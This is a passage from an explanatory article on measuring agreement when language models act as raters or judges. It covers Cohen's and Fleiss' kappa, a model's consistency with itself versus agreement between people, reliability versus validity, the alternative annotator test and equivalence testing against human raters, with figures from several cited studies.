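| Rater 1: no | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Two people agree on 90 percent of one chatbot's answers, but they would agree on 87 percent by chance, so kappa is only 0.23. They then read 100 answers from a weaker chatbot.

| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
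| Rater 1: no | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Agreement falls to 75 percent, but kappa rises to 0.50 because the chance baseline is now 50 percent. Both results meet the 70 percent rule but fall below Krippendorff's lower limit.

Which result is better depends on what the ratings are for. In the first table, the raters agreed on only two of the 12 answers that at least one of them marked as a failure, so a developer could not use these ratings to find the failures. A developer who only wants to know how often the chatbot succeeds would get the same figure from both raters, 93 percent.

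### One rater twice or two raters once

Thresholds for inter-rater reliability assume that different people learn the same codebook, a set of written rules for assigning labels, and apply it separately to the same items. If they agree, another trained person would probably assign similar labels.

Five runs of model A can't show inter-rater reliability, because they all come from one rater. Agreement between the runs measures intra-rater reliability, which is how consistently one rater rates the same items. The human equivalent is having one person label the same items twice, a few weeks apart.

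Models often agree closely with themselves. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, asked ten ChatGPT models whether the patients in 45 real cases needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only self-care. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, studied 21 models that judge other models' answers and repeated the judgments for 16. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five models applied a codebook of 72 labels to teachers' messages to an AI tool, and four of the models did so twice.

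| Study | Runs per item | Randomness setting | Agreement of a model with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopka and Feufel | 10 | default | Fleiss' kappa 0.69 to 0.96, median 0.77 |
| Norman and colleagues | 3 to 5 | temperature zero | average reliability 0.94 on one benchmark, 0.91 on a harder one |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 | lowest available | Cohen's kappa 0.87 to 0.995 |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two sets of ratings. The values for Kopka and Feufel come from their plainest prompt.

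Many of these values would count as excellent between two people. Liu and colleagues note that their models' kappas exceed the agreement between their human coders, which was 0.52. But each of those kappas compares two sets of labels from the same model, while the human figure compares labels from different people. The human figure is also a Jaccard similarity rather than a kappa. It is the number of labels that both coders assigned to a message divided by the number that at least one of them assigned.

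The choice of measure matters a lot with 72 possible labels. If two coders each assign two labels to a message and share one, their Jaccard similarity is 1/3. But they also agree that 69 other labels do not apply, so their percent agreement is 70/72, or 97 percent.

Because the models were so consistent across repeated runs, random variation cannot explain most of their disagreement with the human coders.

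Comparing two different models is somewhere between testing one rater twice and comparing two people trained separately. In Liu and colleagues' study, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.68, with some pairs above the human figure and others below it. The models that agreed most came from three different companies (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8). GPT-4o differed most from the others, although it comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. A researcher therefore can't tell from two models' names whether their agreement is more like one rater's consistency or the agreement between two people.

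Human coders aren't fully independent either. The three in this study compared their labels and discussed difficult cases in three rounds of calibration. The researchers arranged this shared training and could describe it, whereas companies publish little about what their models have in common.

When the researcher compares all the runs of each question in the worked example, A's runs match B's 93 percent of the time, A's match each other 92.5 percent, and B's match each other 95 percent. A therefore agrees with B about as often as it agrees with itself. However, all three figures are high mainly because both models always said yes to seven questions.

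### Reliability without validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model in Kopka and Feufel's study, with a kappa of 0.963. Two physicians had judged that 13 of the 45 cases needed only self-care, and GPT-4.1 got all 13 wrong in all ten runs. When it was instead prompted to compare each case with typical ones and mentally test its decision, its kappa fell to 0.777 but its accuracy over all cases rose from 64 to 73 percent. Across the study's three prompts, GPT-4.1 was least accurate with the one that made it most consistent.

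Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in models that choose the better of two answers. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. To detect such a bias, they showed each pair in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50 percent. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability across runs (0.992) but also the largest position bias (0.192). If every verdict names a winner, one position won about 69 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as consistent (0.988) and had a bias of 0.125, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of only 0.002.

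Validity also depends on what the judge is supposed to detect. On MT-Bench, where the reference is human preference, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar kappas of 0.489 and 0.465. On JudgeBench, where the reference is objective correctness, their kappas were 0.875 and 0.283. A researcher who tested only on MT-Bench might have concluded that the two judges were about equally good.

Agreement with people is usually a better test than agreement between runs, but people can share mistakes too. Liu and colleagues therefore asked an education expert who had not been involved in the coding to compare sets of labels without knowing who or what had produced them. By the usual standard of similarity to the human coders, the models had done badly, averaging 0.30 compared with 0.52 between the humans. But in the 515 comparisons where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the human labels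 265 times and the models' labels 250 times (p = 0.54).

For some labels, the expert thought the human coders had agreed on too narrow an interpretation. When only a model had marked a message as being about English language skills, the expert agreed with the label 61 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when only a human had. But for "tiered scaffolding" (support for students at different levels), the expert agreed 86 percent of the time when only a human had used the label and 27 percent when only a model had.

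This evidence comes from a single expert, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another might have preferred the human interpretation. The results for individual labels are also uncertain, because a typical label had only 18 contested cases. A rate of 50 percent from 18 independent cases has a Wilson interval of 29 to 71 percent. The overall tie depends on which models took part, since Claude Opus 4.8 won 59 percent of its comparisons with humans and Claude Haiku 4.5 won only 37 percent. Still, the study shows that agreement with human coders can differ from an independent expert's judgment, so agreement is not a safe substitute for quality.

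### *Mapping the Mirror*

*Mapping the Mirror* compares how well models and people can describe their own inner workings. It collected claims that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made about how they process information, then tested whether these claims predicted geometric patterns in six other models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. It reports validation rates of 77 to 89 percent, with the highest figure in the title, and describes these rates as comparable to or better than human introspective accuracy in psychological research.

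A validation rate is the share of predictions that pass a test. It is neither inter-rater nor intra-rater reliability, so the 70 percent rule does not apply to it. The study checks what models report against a separate measurement, which is closer to testing validity. This is a better approach than counting how many models describe themselves the same way. The study's code and preregistration are public.

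The rate still needs a chance baseline. Suppose a model claims that it processes moral questions differently from arithmetic, and the test is whether the two kinds of question produce different patterns. Almost any two kinds of question might pass. To find the baseline, a researcher could run the same test on false claims, including reversed versions of the models' own claims. If 80 percent of the false claims also passed, a rate of 89 percent for the real ones would be much less impressive.

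Even a rate well above that baseline would not necessarily show introspection, because the researchers measured different models from the ones that made the claims. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how language models work, so they could make correct claims without introspection, just as a doctor can correctly describe what stress does to other people's hormones without sensing their own.

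*Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) uses a stricter criterion to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge. A model's answers must predict its own internal probabilities better than another model with nearly identical knowledge can. In tests of grammar and word prediction with 21 open models, the paper found no evidence of such privileged access. The models and tasks differed from those in *Mapping the Mirror*, so the result does not refute that paper, but a similar control would help show whether the claims reflect privileged access.

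Comparing models with people has the same problem as the 70 percent rule. People's accuracy about their own minds depends heavily on what they are asked to report, and studies of human introspection normally check people's reports against facts about those people. A fair comparison would need similar claims, the same scoring and a baseline for each group.

*Mapping the Mirror* also concludes that accuracy does not depend on a model's size, because it found no significant differences between the six models. A test can miss a real difference, especially in a small sample, so supporting this conclusion would require an equivalence test.

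An earlier paper in the same series, *Inside the Mirror*, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of reliability. It compared 219 responses from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about their inner workings. Each model's self-descriptions were fairly consistent but differed from those of the other models. Claude's responses tended to use metaphors of experience, GPT-5's described procedures and statistics, and Gemini's used geometry. A study that ran only one model many times would have found a stable self-description and missed these differences.

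### The same questions for people and models

An agreement rate is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on how difficult or ambiguous the items are. Having people judge the same items provides a benchmark for how much agreement is achievable. In *SLR-Eval*, for example, human reviewers and the model judged the same criteria. In *Assessing inter-rater reliability of LLMs with the probability of agreement*, Stevens describes how a prominent education company designs studies to compare model and human raters of educational material.

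A benchmark measured on different items can be badly misleading. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared models' choices between two responses with people's choices in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. Models and people agreed about 70 percent of the time on a collection of general conversations. On academic and legal advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with the site's users only about 30 percent of the time. Unrelated choices between two options would agree about 50 percent of the time, so the model usually preferred the response that the users liked less.

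In the worked example, the researcher could give the eight questions to five people. If all five said yes to the first seven and split three to two on the last, then 4 of the 10 possible pairs of people would match on question 8. Average human agreement would be (7 + 0.4) / 8 = 92.5 percent. The models' 90 percent would then be 2.5 points below the human benchmark instead of 20 points above it.

People and models should also get the same instructions and answer options. If the human raters can choose "unsure" and the models can't, the models will probably agree more often. Training is harder to match. Liu and colleagues gave their models the complete codebook, with definitions the human coders had written, but the coders had also discussed practice cases. A researcher can include practice cases and their agreed answers in the prompt, or recruit people who receive only the written instructions.

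The comparison must also use the same coefficient, computed on the same items. Norman and colleagues report that the judges' raw agreement with people on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, and they attribute this gap to chance agreement. If the three possible verdicts (either answer wins, or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9 percent would give a kappa of 0.77. Its reported kappa is 0.51. For chance alone to explain that value, chance agreement would have to be 69 percent. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

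The researcher can then calculate human and model agreement on the same questions and report the difference with a confidence interval. Human agreement is an estimate from a limited sample of people and questions, so a test that treats it as a fixed number, like the tests against 70 percent, makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model could replace a human rater. The test requires at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It removes one person at a time and compares how well the model and the removed person each agree with the remaining people.

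Suppose three people answer a question with yes, yes and no, and the model says yes. If we remove the third person, the model matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the model wins. If we remove the first person, the model and the first person each match one of the remaining two, and this tie counts in favor of both.

Over all items, let ρ_model be the share on which the model does at least as well as the removed person, and ρ_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if the data show, with a significance test, that:

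ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

The test includes the allowance ε because human work costs more. With ε = 0.1, a model with a ρ of 0.80 could beat a person with a ρ of 0.85, given enough items. The researcher repeats the test for each person and corrects for the number of tests. The researcher then accepts the model as a replacement if it beats at least half of the people, which means two when there are three.

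Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on nine of them. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better. However, the correction accounts for the number of people in each test, not the number of models and prompts tried, so each extra combination makes a lucky pass more likely.

Lopsided questions are a problem here too. If three people say yes to almost every item, a model that always says yes will tie nearly every comparison and pass because of the allowance ε. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for such data. The eight questions in the worked example would be too few and too lopsided for the standard test. Even with better questions, the test would compare A or B with people. It could support a claim that one of them can replace a human rater, but it would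 not measure how well they agree with each other.

### Testing for equivalence

Unlike the usual significance test, an equivalence test has the null hypothesis that the true difference is large enough to matter, so a study can't pass merely because it is too small to detect a difference. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. One test then checks whether the difference is less than the margin above zero, and another checks whether it is less than the margin below zero. Both must be significant, so the result depends on the larger p-value.

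*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers calculate alpha for a group of people, replace one person at a time with GPT-4o mini, and test whether alpha stays about the same. The margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who judged the same items, multiplied by a chosen fraction. They use 100 items from each of two datasets, one in which people rated movies from 1 to 5 and one in which they judged whether politicians' statements were true. As a control, they replace people with random labels.

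| | Movie ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, model replaces one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, random labels replace one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Equivalence margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Deciding p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Deciding p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed for movie ratings but failed for political statements. He and colleagues suggest that movie ratings mostly follow common opinions, which a model can learn from its training text, while fact-checking depends on knowledge and political beliefs that vary between people. The model also avoided the labels "true" and "false" and stayed near the middle of the scale.

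The test could not establish that the model was equivalent to people, but this does not show that it behaved differently from them. Adding the model to the group hardly changed alpha. Random labels also failed the test, but they came closer to passing, with a lower deciding p-value than the model's. A likely reason is that replacing one of 43 people has little effect on alpha, whatever labels replace theirs. Random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well within the margin of 0.034. The margin also varied widely when the researchers repeated the procedure.

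The pass on movie ratings has a different weakness, which is that the test used the number of bootstrap samples as its sample size. The researchers drew 300 bootstrap samples from the same 100 items, but they could have chosen any number, and on the movie data the p-values tended to fall as the number rose. Adding bootstrap samples has the same effect as duplicating the results, though He and colleagues interpret the lower p-values as greater stability. A sounder version would check whether the middle 90 percent of the bootstrap differences in alpha lies within the margin. Extra bootstrap samples would then make the estimate of that range more precise without narrowing the range itself.

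Even a sound pass would need careful wording, because a model can be indistinguishable from a group whose members hardly agree with each other. The human raters' alphas of 0.199 and 0.098 are far below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667, which is unsurprising for movie ratings because people have different tastes.

### How many human raters

The alternative annotator test requires at least three people, but a good benchmark often needs more. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, calibrated on five sets of human ratings covering topics such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few to compare models reproducibly, and capturing the range of human opinion generally took more than ten.

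About 1,000 ratings could be enough if the researchers divided them well between items and human raters. If only the majority answer matters, it is better to have many items with a few raters each, such as 333 items with three raters. If the spread of opinion matters, it is better to have fewer items with more raters, such as 50 items with 20 raters.

Human agreement in a small study depends on the spread of opinion, not only on the majority answer. Once there are enough questions for a useful confidence interval, it is therefore better to add people than questions. If ten people each answered 40 questions, one person with unusual views would influence the result much less than in a group of three.
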